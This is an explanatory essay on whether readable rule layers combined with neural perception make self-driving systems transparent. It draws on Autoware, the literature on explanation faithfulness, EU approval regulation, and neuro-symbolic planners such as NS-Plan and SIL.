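# Do interpretable rules added to learned perception make a driving system more transparent?

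## The parts of a driving system and where rules are attached

A self-driving car runs on software that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, throttle and braking. Nearly all such software contains neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from numbers tuned on large sets of examples instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Neural networks are very good at recognising pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights, but it is hard to tell why a network produced a particular output. Many designers therefore combine the networks with rules that a person can read, and describe the result as transparent. Researchers call this combination a hybrid or neuro-symbolic system. The rules can be attached to different parts of the system, and how much they reveal about the car depends on where they are attached.

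### From the sensors to the brakes

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a simulation tutorial called *Driving through a crosswalk*, in which a car stops at a pedestrian crossing. The user first sets the traffic light to red. The car stops, and the display shows the traffic light as the only reason. When the user puts a pedestrian on the crossing, the crossing appears as a second reason. After a short while, the display may show only the traffic light again, although the pedestrian is still there. If the user nudges the pedestrian, both reasons reappear.

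This is about as readable as a driving decision gets, but the user placed the pedestrian and set the colour of the light, so there is no question of whether the car recognised them correctly. On a real road, the system has to do a lot of processing, including recognising pedestrians and lights, before it can display a reason.

A driving system starts with its sensors, which are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The perception model, in practice several neural networks, turns the sensor data into statements about the road. In the default setup described in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, a network called CenterPoint searches the lidar points for objects in a square extending 76.8 metres from the car in each direction, and keeps the candidates that score at least 0.35. A tracker matches these detections from one moment to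 the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its speed. Another step uses the lanes on the map to predict where each object will go. The software handles traffic lights separately. It uses their positions on the map to estimate where a light should be in the camera image, then a network finds the light's exact outline and a classifier assigns the colour.

Perception outputs a scene description, which is a list of objects, positions and map features. The message format in Autoware's *Perception* gives each object a probability that it exists, one of twelve labels (such as "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "animal") with its own probability, a position with an error estimate, and several predicted paths. A traffic light gets a colour, a shape and a confidence value. Anyone can read this list, but every entry that a network supplied is an estimate.

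The planner takes the scene description and chooses the path and speed the car should follow. Autoware's default planner consists of hand-written rules, and Autoware's *Crosswalk* documents the one for crossings. The rule compares how long the car and the pedestrian each need to reach the point where their paths would meet. With the documentation's example settings, the car drives on if it will get there more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after. Otherwise, the planner inserts a stop, for example when the car is 5 seconds from the point and the pedestrian is 6 seconds away. The rule applies only while the pedestrians' own light is green or unknown, and an optional setting cancels the stop if it would require braking too hard. Finally, the control software turns the planned path and speed into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

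The same document mentions a problem that reading the rule would not reveal. Perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, and the rule, working as written, then makes the car stop suddenly.

### Why engineers call a network a black box

A neural network is called a "black box" even though its owner can read all of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle in 1989. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units, a laser image of 8 by 32 and one extra feedback unit, passed them through 29 hidden units, and had 46 outputs for how sharply to turn. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that comes to about 36,600 weights. One could print them all, but none would be labelled "edge of the road", and the steering at any moment would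 depend on thousands of them at once.

Modern driving networks are far larger. The Autoware Foundation has published the weights of its own camera-based driving network. The weights are easy to inspect but hard to connect to pedestrians and red lights. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* warns that it is hard to understand what networks of this type have learned.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

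Autoware's default system is modular: separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and pass data to each other in fixed formats. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes modular pipelines as the dominant design for more than two decades. Investigators can use the recorded data to work out which module failed. If the car ran a red light, for example, the recorded scene description shows whether perception reported green or the planner mishandled a red. Kapse considers this a key advantage, but notes that a misread traffic light can pass through the later modules and end in a collision. The scene description is also incomplete, because a typical detector passes on only a box and a class label, and the planner never receives the rest of the scene.

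In an end-to-end system, one network learns the whole task, from sensor data to driving commands or a path. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, a single network replaced the entire chain, along with thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Such a system may have no list of objects. The fully end-to-end design on Autoware's roadmap has no traffic light detector, and any information about a light exists only as a pattern of numbers inside the network.

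Many designs fall in between. Some end-to-end networks learn to detect objects as a side task, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats intermediate outputs as a way to recover some interpretability. That seems right, but the network does not necessarily use these outputs to drive. It could correctly detect a pedestrian but brake for something else. In the robotaxi company Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model exchange explicit objects and road features, as well as embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers without assigned names. A log of the objects would therefore record only some of what the later parts received.

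The industry has not settled on one design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies building end-to-end systems, and quotes a Waymo vice president who says purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety requirements. Axios also points out that Waymo would benefit from the standards it favours because of its head start.

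### Four places for readable structure

The rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" is much simpler than Autoware's, but it is enough to compare the options. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a running example, with dashcam images as input. "Red light" and "pedestrian" are concepts, meaning named properties of the scene that a network predicts. A rule layer is a set of explicit rules that takes concepts, or a whole scene description, and produces, restricts or checks a decision.

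| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What stays learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules compute the decision | Concepts predicted from sensor data | A decision, with a record of the facts and rules behind it | The perception model |
| Concept bottleneck in a learned planner | Sensor data or a scene description | Named concepts, and a decision computed only from them | The concepts and the step from concepts to decision |
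| Rules check a learned planner | Proposed paths, the map and the scene description | The paths that pass, or an override such as emergency braking | The perception model and the planner |
| Rules used only in training | In training, network outputs or driving examples; on the road, sensor data | In training, a penalty or a worked example; on the road, the network's decision | Everything that makes the decision on the road |

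**Rules that compute the decision.** Suppose the rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the network looks at an image and gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule yields "stop" with probability 0.92. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, works this way. Given the concepts, a decision that contradicts the rule gets a probability of exactly zero. A reader can redo the arithmetic by hand, but not the step from the image to 0.9. Marconato and colleagues add that developers usually train such systems on correct decisions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network then has to learn what "red light" should refer to from those decisions.

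**A concept bottleneck** also requires the network to predict named concepts first and bases the decision only on them, but nobody writes the rule. Training might instead produce a formula such as 5 × red light + 4 × pedestrian − 2, with the car stopping whenever the result is above zero (the numbers are invented). For the image above, this gives 4.5 + 0.8 − 2 = 3.3, so the car stops. A formula this short is nearly as easy to read as a written rule. If the part after the concepts is a large network, the reader can see the list of concepts but little about how they lead to the decision.

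**Rules that check or overrule a learned planner.** A learned planner proposes one or more paths, and the rules reject any that break a limit. Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* takes candidate paths, the map, the car's position and the detected objects, and outputs only the paths that pass every check. Autoware also has checks for traffic light and crossing rules, although version 2.0.0 does not start them by default. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes monitors that reject a plan or trigger emergency braking, and a planner that removes illegal manoeuvres, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone, before the car can choose them. A red-light check would reject any path that runs a red light, but it would not explain why the learned planner proposed that path or why it preferred one legal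 path to another.

Waymo has a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes that layer as AI-based, so the limits may be explicit while part of the software that applies them is learned.

**Rules used only to train a network.** One method, the semantic loss, adds a penalty during training when the network's concepts do not fit the rule and the correct decision. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the concept combinations that do fit. In the example, if the correct decision was "stop", the fitting combinations have probability 0.92 and the penalty is about 0.08. If the correct decision was "go", they have probability 0.08 and the penalty is about 2.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty. After training, the network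 produces its decision directly, without using the rule, and Marconato and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the decision will obey it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses rules in training differently. Its developers recorded which constraints a rule-based planner applied and which options it discarded, then used those records to teach reasoning to a network that handles both images and language. With three cameras, the average error of the predicted path over three seconds fell by 45%. The developers also argue that engineers and regulators can now trace each reasoning step. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the records help teach the network, but much weaker evidence that its reasoning can be traced. The network now produces the reasoning itself, and it can learn to write good reasons and drive well without its driving depending on those reasons.

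### What the designers claim

The case for adding rules is sensible. Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, concede that a fully interpretable driving system is probably impractical. They propose readable models for high-level decisions and black-box models for perception, with the black-box part kept as small as possible, so that engineers can find and fix faults. Gilpin and Ilievski, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, expect explicit knowledge to make traffic systems easier to explain because software can put it into human-readable form. Manas and colleagues consider rule-based systems well suited to explanation because they work with legal concepts that people already understand. Marconato and colleagues share this expectation, but only if the concepts are correctly grounded. Grounding is the link between a concept's name and the thing in the world that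 makes the network output it.

"Transparent" covers three separate claims here. Suppose the car stops and the display gives "red light" as the reason.

1. The rules can be read. Anyone can look up the rule about red lights and judge whether it is a good one.
2. The facts given to the rules are true. There really was a red light. This depends on grounding, and a network can get the grounding wrong and still stop at the right moments, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.
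3. The stated reason produced the action. The car braked because of the red light, which makes the explanation faithful and not merely plausible to the person reading it.

A rule can be readable, its input can be correct, and that input can be what caused the car to act. Any of these can hold while another fails. When Autoware's perception mistakes a pole for a pedestrian and the car stops, the rule is readable and the detection did cause the stop, but the detection was wrong. Now suppose a car with a learned planner and a rule check brakes at a red light. The rule is readable and the light is red, but the red light didn't start the braking, because the planner was already slowing for the car in front.

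## What counts as an explanation of a driving decision

"Why did the car stop?" can be a request for several different things, and an answer to one may not answer another. Suppose a car approaches a red light at a junction. Steam from a manhole drifts across the lane 12 metres before the stop line, and the perception model classifies it as a stationary van. A learned planner brakes and stops the car just short of the steam. A separate program then applies the rule "stop if there is a red light or a vehicle blocking the lane" to the scene description and shows the passenger the message "Stopped for red light".

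### Four answers to one question

**A derivation** shows that the decision follows from the written rules and the scene description. The message on the screen qualifies because the scene description contains a red light. "Stopped for a vehicle" would also qualify, because the description contains a van too. A derivation can be correct even if the scene description is wrong.

A **cause** is something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. Suppose engineers replay the recording with the light changed to green, and the car still stops at the same spot. They then restore the red light and remove the steam, and the car drives on to the stop line. The car originally stopped where it did because perception reported a van, not because the light was red.

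*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation and gives a more exact test, which comes from Halpern and Pearl. The cause and the event must both have happened, the event would not have happened if the cause had been different, and the cause must contain nothing irrelevant. The result depends on how one describes the event. For "the car stopped 12 metres before the line", the reported van passes the test alone. For "the car stopped", only the van and the light together pass, because the car would still have stopped somewhere if only one of them had been removed.

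A **justification** explains why a decision was good. As Miller points out, it need not describe how the system reached the decision. The red light justifies stopping because the car was not allowed to cross the line, but the van does not justify it because no van was there.

**A contrast** explains why one thing happened and not another. Miller counts it among the most important findings for AI researchers that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind, which the review calls the foil. This passenger expected the car to stop at the line. The red light doesn't answer the passenger's question, because it would explain stopping at the line equally well. Miller gives the example of a woman who opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

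| Test | "Because of the red light" | "Because perception reported a van" |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation: does "stop" follow from the rule and the scene description? | Yes | Yes |
| Cause: would the car have behaved differently without it? | No | Yes |
| Justification: was it a good reason to stop? | Yes | No, the lane was clear |
| Contrast: does it explain stopping here and not at the line? | No | Yes |

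A different foil changes the last row. If the passenger wonders why the car didn't go around the obstacle, the reported van no longer explains the decision, although it still caused the stop. The explanation might be that a bus was in the next lane.

A foil is a different outcome, whereas the "what if" used to find a cause changes an input, such as making a red light green. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate the two, and that the difference is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes. The difference matters in driving because a planner chooses among many paths and speeds, not just between stopping and going.

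Some philosophers doubt that every explanation needs a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think some why-questions are just about how a fact came about and should be answered with an unbroken chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrasts without special treatment. Designers of driving systems don't need to settle this, since some people will want a contrast and others the whole chain.

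### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two properties of explanations for language-processing software, and the definitions work equally well for cars. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

Suppose a car stops at a red light because its perception system has detected a van in a lane that is actually empty. "Stopped for red light" is a plausible explanation, because the passenger can see the light, but it is unfaithful because the light did not cause the stop. "Stopped for a van" would seem absurd to the passenger, but it is faithful and more useful because it reveals the perception error.

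A designer may still prefer the plausible explanation. Miller observes that the explainer may want to build trust while the listener wants to understand, and accepts that a convincing explanation could sometimes be better than a more likely one. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Their warning seems right for cars too, because a passenger who believes the red-light message has no reason to report a fault that could later cause a crash.

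Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps people make better decisions doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

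They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. For example, the red-light message might be reliable at simple junctions on clear days but unreliable in steam.

Simulatability is whether a person can work out the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, applies this to the model itself, so a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. The rule about red lights and vehicles easily meets this standard. ALVINN, a small steering network from 1989, fails it because a person doing one multiplication per second would need about ten hours to go through its roughly 36,600 weights and produce a single steering output.

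Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A large model can also take only a few steps to make each decision. For example, a balanced decision tree with 4,096 endpoints is too large to keep in mind, but reaching any one of them takes only 12 yes-or-no questions.

Researchers also use forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, to test whether an explanation is faithful. People see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's decision. The test assumes that two models that make the same decisions also reason in the same way. That assumption is risky for cars, because a passenger who has read "this car stops for red lights" could predict almost every stop at a busy junction even if the planner was responding to the brake lights of the cars ahead.

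### Readable models or explanations added afterwards

One way to avoid the risk of a misleading added explanation is to use a model that people can read in the first place, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018. In Jacovi and Goldberg's summary of her argument, inherently interpretable models are meant to provide more faithful explanations than methods that interpret a black box afterwards.

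If an added explanation matched the model in every case, one could discard the model and drive with the explanation instead. If it doesn't, some of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. Suppose an explanation program matches the planner's decisions 99% of the time, and the planner makes ten decisions a second. The two would differ about six times a minute. Even when the decisions match, the reason given can be wrong, as it was in the steam case.

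Bellone and colleagues warn that explanations in fluent English can also be very misleading. They say that a language model can always produce an understandable account of what a car did, but that this account gives engineers nothing useful for debugging.

The usual reply to Rudin is that raw sensor data has no readable features on which to build an interpretable model. Lipton mentions credit scores that a fairly simple formula computes from inputs such as the number of late payments. Each of those inputs means something by itself. A camera supplies only pixel values, about six million of them in a two-megapixel colour image. "Stop if the red value of pixel 41,207 is above 200" is readable but useless as a rule, because the same pixel might show a traffic light in one image and the sky in the next.

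Lipton's discussion partly supports this reply. It describes a form of transparency called decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. But Lipton also counts raw inputs as an advantage of neural networks, because they are at least intuitively meaningful, whereas simpler models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well. Both points are fair, since a person can understand a whole image at a glance, but a rule has to refer to something in the image, and single pixels are unsuitable for this.

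Some explanations describe a change in the input that would have changed the decision. "If the light had been green, the car would have driven on" is useful because "green light" means something to people. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that in deep neural networks, such explanations produce adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that people may not notice, although the network's output changes. The smallest change that would make the car drive on might be a faint speckle across the camera image, which would be a real cause but wouldn't help a passenger understand the decision.

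A hybrid system avoids part of the problem by using a network to turn pixels into concepts and then applying rules to the concepts. Rudin's argument is strong for the step from concepts to decision, because a short rule can make the decision itself and nobody needs to approximate it. The argument is much weaker for the step from pixels to concepts, because a network produces the concepts. "Red light" and "van" look as meaningful as a count of late payments, but one of them was false in the steam case.

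Jacovi and Goldberg would also test the readable part, because they consider inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, a mechanism that assigns different weights to parts of a network's input. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they faithfully explained the network's decisions.

### What different people need to know

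The passenger in the steam case probably wants to know why the car stopped so early. Miller found that people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and that they expect one or two causes, not a complete list. The message "Stopped early: possible vehicle ahead" would be enough. A full rule trace would probably not help, since Miller argues that most lay users cannot interpret a causal chain, however a designer presents it. Adding "72% vehicle" would not help much either, because probabilities are less effective than causes.

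A safety driver, who supervises a test car and takes over if something goes wrong, mainly needs to know what the car has detected and what it is about to do. The driver needs this before the car acts, so simulatability matters more here than a detailed account afterwards. Owners of partly automated cars have a similar job without the same training. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 US drivers to examine the "folk theories" that such owners form about how their cars make decisions.

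An engineer needs a cause specific enough to fix. Bellone and colleagues list four possible sources of a bad decision: measurement errors, interactions the model didn't capture, truly unknown circumstances, and a change to conditions the model wasn't trained for. "Perception reported a van" narrows the search to perception, but doesn't show whether the lidar returned bad data or the training examples included too little steam. The engineer also needs the sensor data, the intermediate outputs, and a way to replay the scene with changes.

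Now suppose a lorry hits the stopped car from behind. A crash investigator needs the unbroken chain of causes that Van Bouwel and Weber describe, from the sensor readings to the brakes, in the right order. The investigator also has to decide whether the stop was justified, and must not confuse its justification with its cause. If the only surviving record is "Stopped for red light", the investigator could wrongly conclude that the perception model was not at fault.

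Regulators have to judge a type of vehicle before it has encountered most of the situations it will face, so an explanation of why one car stopped on one occasion is of limited use to them. They need to know which rules the car is supposed to follow, why those rules are safe, and how often the car follows them across many situations.

### What the EU requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving the automated driving systems of vehicles that can operate without a driver. It covers vehicles that work in a fixed area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

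Manufacturers must list in writing all input and sensed variables and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. They must also explain the control strategies and how the system makes decisions. The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the system implements it. Describing the effect of each variable is easy for a hand-written rule about pedestrian crossings, but nobody could do it for each of the millions of pixel values that a network takes in. A manufacturer would have to describe those inputs in much broader terms.

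The requirements for recording individual events are narrower. The system must record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, failures, requests to a remote operator, lane changes and the start of emergency operation. Most lane-change entries need to be stored only if they come within 30 seconds before certain other events, such as a collision. Ordinary stops are not on the list, so the gentle stop for steam would not require an entry.

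If the software treated the steam as an emergency, it would have to record the start of emergency operation, the date, the position, the time and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The regulation does not define what a reason must contain, so "obstacle" might be enough. The required data do not include the scene description, the camera images or a rule trace. The time only has to be accurate to within one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres. An investigator could not rely on the recorded time to tell whether the car began braking just before or just after a light changed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, and left these recording requirements unchanged.

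The regulation requires that passengers receive adequate information wherever it is needed for safe operation, and that the system signal major failures to them. It does not require the car to give a reason for each manoeuvre.

For approval, the authority also tests selected functions on a track and checks the system's overall behaviour in real traffic. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that the scenario-based tests evaluate how the whole system behaves rather than the mechanisms of specific components. The regulation's text mostly supports this, but the authority must also simulate faults in individual units and check how the system reacts. Such a test can show whether the car copes with a broken camera, but not why a system with a working camera and a working network identified steam as a van.

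Eriksson builds on Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, which distinguishes three forms of opacity. Companies or states may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the nature and scale of machine learning may make it hard to understand. Eriksson extends this account to behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open physical environment.

Readable rules help with some of these more than others. They make a system easier to understand for people without technical training and can replace part of the machine learning, but they don't help the public if the company keeps them secret. They also leave much of the opacity that Eriksson adds. For example, Autoware's rule for crossings compares when the car and the pedestrian will arrive. Anyone can read the rule, but if the pedestrian slows down because the car is slowing down, both arrival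 times change, and reading the rule is not enough to predict who will go first.

Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves these uncertainties, and that regulators and manufacturers instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the road. What happens in traffic then becomes important evidence, which outsiders may not get to see. The road-safety organisation ETSC complains in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that reports of failures and near-collisions involving driver-assistance systems in Europe go to the authorities but remain closed to independent researchers and the public.

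## What a rule layer lets a reader see

### A van, a solid line and four rules

Suppose a van has broken down in a lane with a kerb on one side and a solid white line on the other. A car that never crosses a solid line would have to wait behind the van, possibly for hours. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes this problem under French law. Crossing the line breaks the traffic code, but nobody would blame a driver who waited a reasonable time and then crossed it safely.

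A rule layer could handle the van with four rules, listed here from most to least important (the rules and numbers are invented):

1. Oncoming rule: do not enter the oncoming lane unless it is clear for 150 metres.
2. Clearance rule: keep at least 1 metre from a stopped vehicle.
3. Waiting rule: do not wait behind a stopped vehicle for more than 60 seconds.
4. Line rule: do not cross a solid line.

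According to the scene description, the van has been stationary for 75 seconds, the line is solid, and the oncoming lane is clear for 180 metres. Passing inside the lane would leave a gap of 0.4 metres to the van, and crossing the line would leave 1.2 metres. The software then compares each option with the rules.

| Option | Rule it breaks | Fact responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Waiting rule | The van has been stationary for 75 seconds |
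| Squeeze past inside the lane | Clearance rule | The gap would be 0.4 metres |
| Cross the line | Line rule | The line is solid |

Every option breaks a rule, so the choice depends on the rules' order of importance. The line rule ranks lowest, so the car crosses the line. The table and the ranking together make up the rule trace.

A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, an idea that Censi and colleagues introduced in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Under the definition in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can outrank another, two can be equally important, or two can have no ranking relative to each other. Censi and colleagues leave some pairs unranked on purpose so that the software can settle details the designers don't care about, and the ranking alone would not explain those choices.

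The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses six ranked rules. In one scenario it crosses a solid line to overtake a car from the shoulder. In another, its own car is slow enough to stop in time, so the planner halts, which breaks a less important speed rule.

### What a reader can do with the trace

Anyone can check the derivation by going through the table. If the car had crossed the line with only 120 metres clear, the reader would know that the software had a bug or that something other than the rules had made the decision.

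A reader can also find the decisive rules by deleting one at a time and checking whether the car's action changes. Without the line rule, the car would still cross the line. Without the waiting rule, it would wait, and without the clearance rule, it would squeeze past the van. The waiting and clearance rules were therefore decisive, though a passenger would probably be thinking about the solid line.

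An engineer can edit the rules just as easily. If the engineer raises the waiting limit to 120 seconds, the car waits another 45 seconds. If the engineer ranks the line rule above the waiting rule, the car stays behind the van until someone tows the van away. To make changes like these in a neural network, the engineer would have to retrain it on new examples and then test what else had changed.

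Most valuably, a reader can prove something about every possible scene. For example, they can prove that the car will never pull out from behind the van into the oncoming lane while the scene description lists a vehicle there within 150 metres. Pulling out would break the most important rule, and waiting would break at most a less important one, so the car always waits. The proof assumes that the car can wait, so it doesn't apply if an oncoming vehicle appears when the car is already beside the van. It also assumes that the scene description is accurate. If perception misses an oncoming motorcycle, the car can pull out in front of it even though the proof is valid.

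Formal proofs have the same limits, since they can rule out certain outcomes only under their stated assumptions. Manas and colleagues describe work by Rizaldi and colleagues, who used the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL to verify rules about safe following distances. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) promise that their system's decisions will always be correct "provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct". This is true, but getting the modeling and inputs right is most of what makes driving difficult.

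### Answer set programming

AUTO-DISCERN uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and a program called a solver works out what follows. A rule might look like this:

`cross :- van_stopped, not oncoming_vehicle.`

The rule means "cross if a van has stopped and nothing indicates an oncoming vehicle". *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes an answer set as a consistent collection of statements that satisfies all the rules. A choice rule generates the candidates, here waiting, squeezing past and crossing. An integrity constraint removes unacceptable ones, such as entering an occupied oncoming lane. Weak constraints express preferences among the rest, so they can encode the ranking of the other three rules.

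The solver treats "not oncoming vehicle" as true whenever it cannot derive "oncoming vehicle", even if nothing shows that the lane is empty. This makes it easy to write general rules with exceptions, such as Kothawade and colleagues' example of changing lanes to pass a slow vehicle unless the other lanes are blocked. When a new fact arrives, the solver withdraws any conclusion that no longer holds. The drawback is that if perception fails to detect a vehicle, the solver proceeds as if the vehicle were not there.

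Kothawade and colleagues catalogued 35 driving rules and thought people do not use many more. At each moment, their system turns the scene into facts, chooses an action such as "brake" or "change lane left", and records why. They chose a solver called s(CASP) because it produces a proof tree for each conclusion. They list the lack of such a justification as a drawback of solvers like Clingo, a widely used alternative. Their claim that every decision can be explained rests on this design, not on a test with readers.

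### When a language model writes the rules

The rules in AUTO-DISCERN stay the same from one moment to the next. In NS-Plan, a language model writes new ones during the drive. Its developers, Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, argue that people cannot write rules for every unusual situation in advance. The November 2026 version works in five steps:

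1. Software turns the output of the perception networks into facts. Each object gets a category, distance, speed, heading and estimated time to collision, among other things.
2. The language model Qwen3 reads these facts and writes three to six suggestions. Each one names an action (there are nine, including "nudge left" and "yield"), one of six target speeds, and a type such as emergency, safety precaution or legal compliance.
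3. A program checks the suggestions for formatting errors and contradictions, and sends them back to Qwen3 if it finds any.
4. Clingo combines the suggestions with fixed safety rules and picks one action and speed. Emergencies outrank safety precautions, which outrank compliance and efficiency.
5. The planner converts this decision into learned numbers that influence the shape of the path and its initial speed. A simple physical model of the car calculates a path, and a network adds a limited correction.

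For the broken-down van, Qwen3 might output "nudge left, slow, safety precaution" and "keep lane, zero, legal compliance". Clingo would select nudging left because safety precautions outrank compliance. A reader can follow that step, but the record doesn't explain why Qwen3 produced those suggestions or labelled them as it did. If Qwen3 labelled stopping as the safety precaution and nudging left as efficiency, the car would stay where it was. Both versions are correctly formatted and free of contradictions.

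An inspector also has very little to review in advance. In the simulated driving test described below, Qwen3 refreshed its suggestions every 1.5 seconds, producing between 120 and 240 suggestions a minute. An inspector could prove that an emergency suggestion always takes priority over a compliance suggestion, but not that Qwen3 will suggest an emergency stop when a child runs into the road. Only the fixed safety rules could offer that kind of guarantee.

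Clingo's decision, such as "nudge left, slow," affects the car's path only through learned numbers, and a network then adjusts the result. Training encourages the network to match the decision but doesn't guarantee that the path will carry it out.

Wei and AbdAlmageed tested how well NS-Plan drives, but not whether people understood its decisions better. They compared it with MomAD, an end-to-end planner whose training setup they reused. Two of the tests use nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The planner proposes a path, and the evaluators compare it with the path the car took and check it for collisions. In the third test, Bench2Drive, the planner drives a simulated car along 220 routes.

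| Test | Measure | MomAD | NS-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, next 3 seconds | Average distance from the recorded path | 0.60 m | 0.49 m |
| nuScenes, next 3 seconds | Collision rate | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Turning scenes only, next 3 seconds | Collision rate | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| nuScenes, seconds 4 to 6 | Collision rate | 1.46% | 0.65% |
| Turning scenes only, seconds 4 to 6 | Collision rate | 1.58% | 0.49% |
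| Bench2Drive | Successful routes | 18.11% | 21.82% |

The improvement on turns is large, but on the full set of scenes the collision rate at one second rose from 0.01% to 0.03%. The developers attribute this increase partly to the time a decision needs to take effect. Bench2Drive is the more realistic test because the car's actions affect the situations it faces next. NS-Plan succeeded on about 48 of its 220 routes.

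Wei and AbdAlmageed also switched parts of the system off. With the rules but without the physical model, the average distance from the recorded path fell from 0.60 to 0.49 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.11%. With both, the figures were 0.48 metres and 0.08%. These results show that the solver's decisions affect the paths on average, which is more than many explanation methods can show, but they don't establish that any particular decision produced a particular path.

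Qwen3's suggestions can also be out of date by the time Clingo uses them. Clingo takes about 2.5 milliseconds per decision, but Qwen3 takes about a second to write its suggestions. In Bench2Drive, Clingo therefore made ten decisions a second using suggestions that could be 1.5 seconds old or more. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. A useful trace would have to record when Qwen3 wrote each suggestion and what the road looked like at that moment.

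### Rules learned from labelled scenes

Another approach is to learn the rules once, before the car drives. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) presents SIL, a system that learns highway rules by inductive logic programming. A person labels artificial traffic scenes, for example by marking whether moving right would be fatal, and a program searches for a rule that fits the labels.

Each scene divides the car's surroundings into eight sectors. A sector is empty or contains a vehicle that is faster than, slower than, or about as fast as the car. The search starts with simple conditions that fit a positive example, such as "a vehicle occupies the right sector". It drops conditions that also fit a negative example and makes the remaining ones more specific. One resulting rule is that moving right is fatal if a vehicle occupies the right sector or there is no valid lane there.

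SIL has ten such rules. Two identify fatal lane changes, three identify risky actions, two determine which lane change is better, and three control speed. The car rules out fatal actions and takes risky ones only if nothing else is left. It then picks the most efficient of the remaining actions.

With so few rules, a reader can quickly spot a questionable one. SIL's target speed is 110 km/h, but it treats any gap of more than 15 metres to the vehicle in front as safe. At 110 km/h, the car covers 15 metres in about half a second. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 55 metres at that speed. The developers set the 15-metre limit by hand, because such programs are not designed to learn from continuous numbers.

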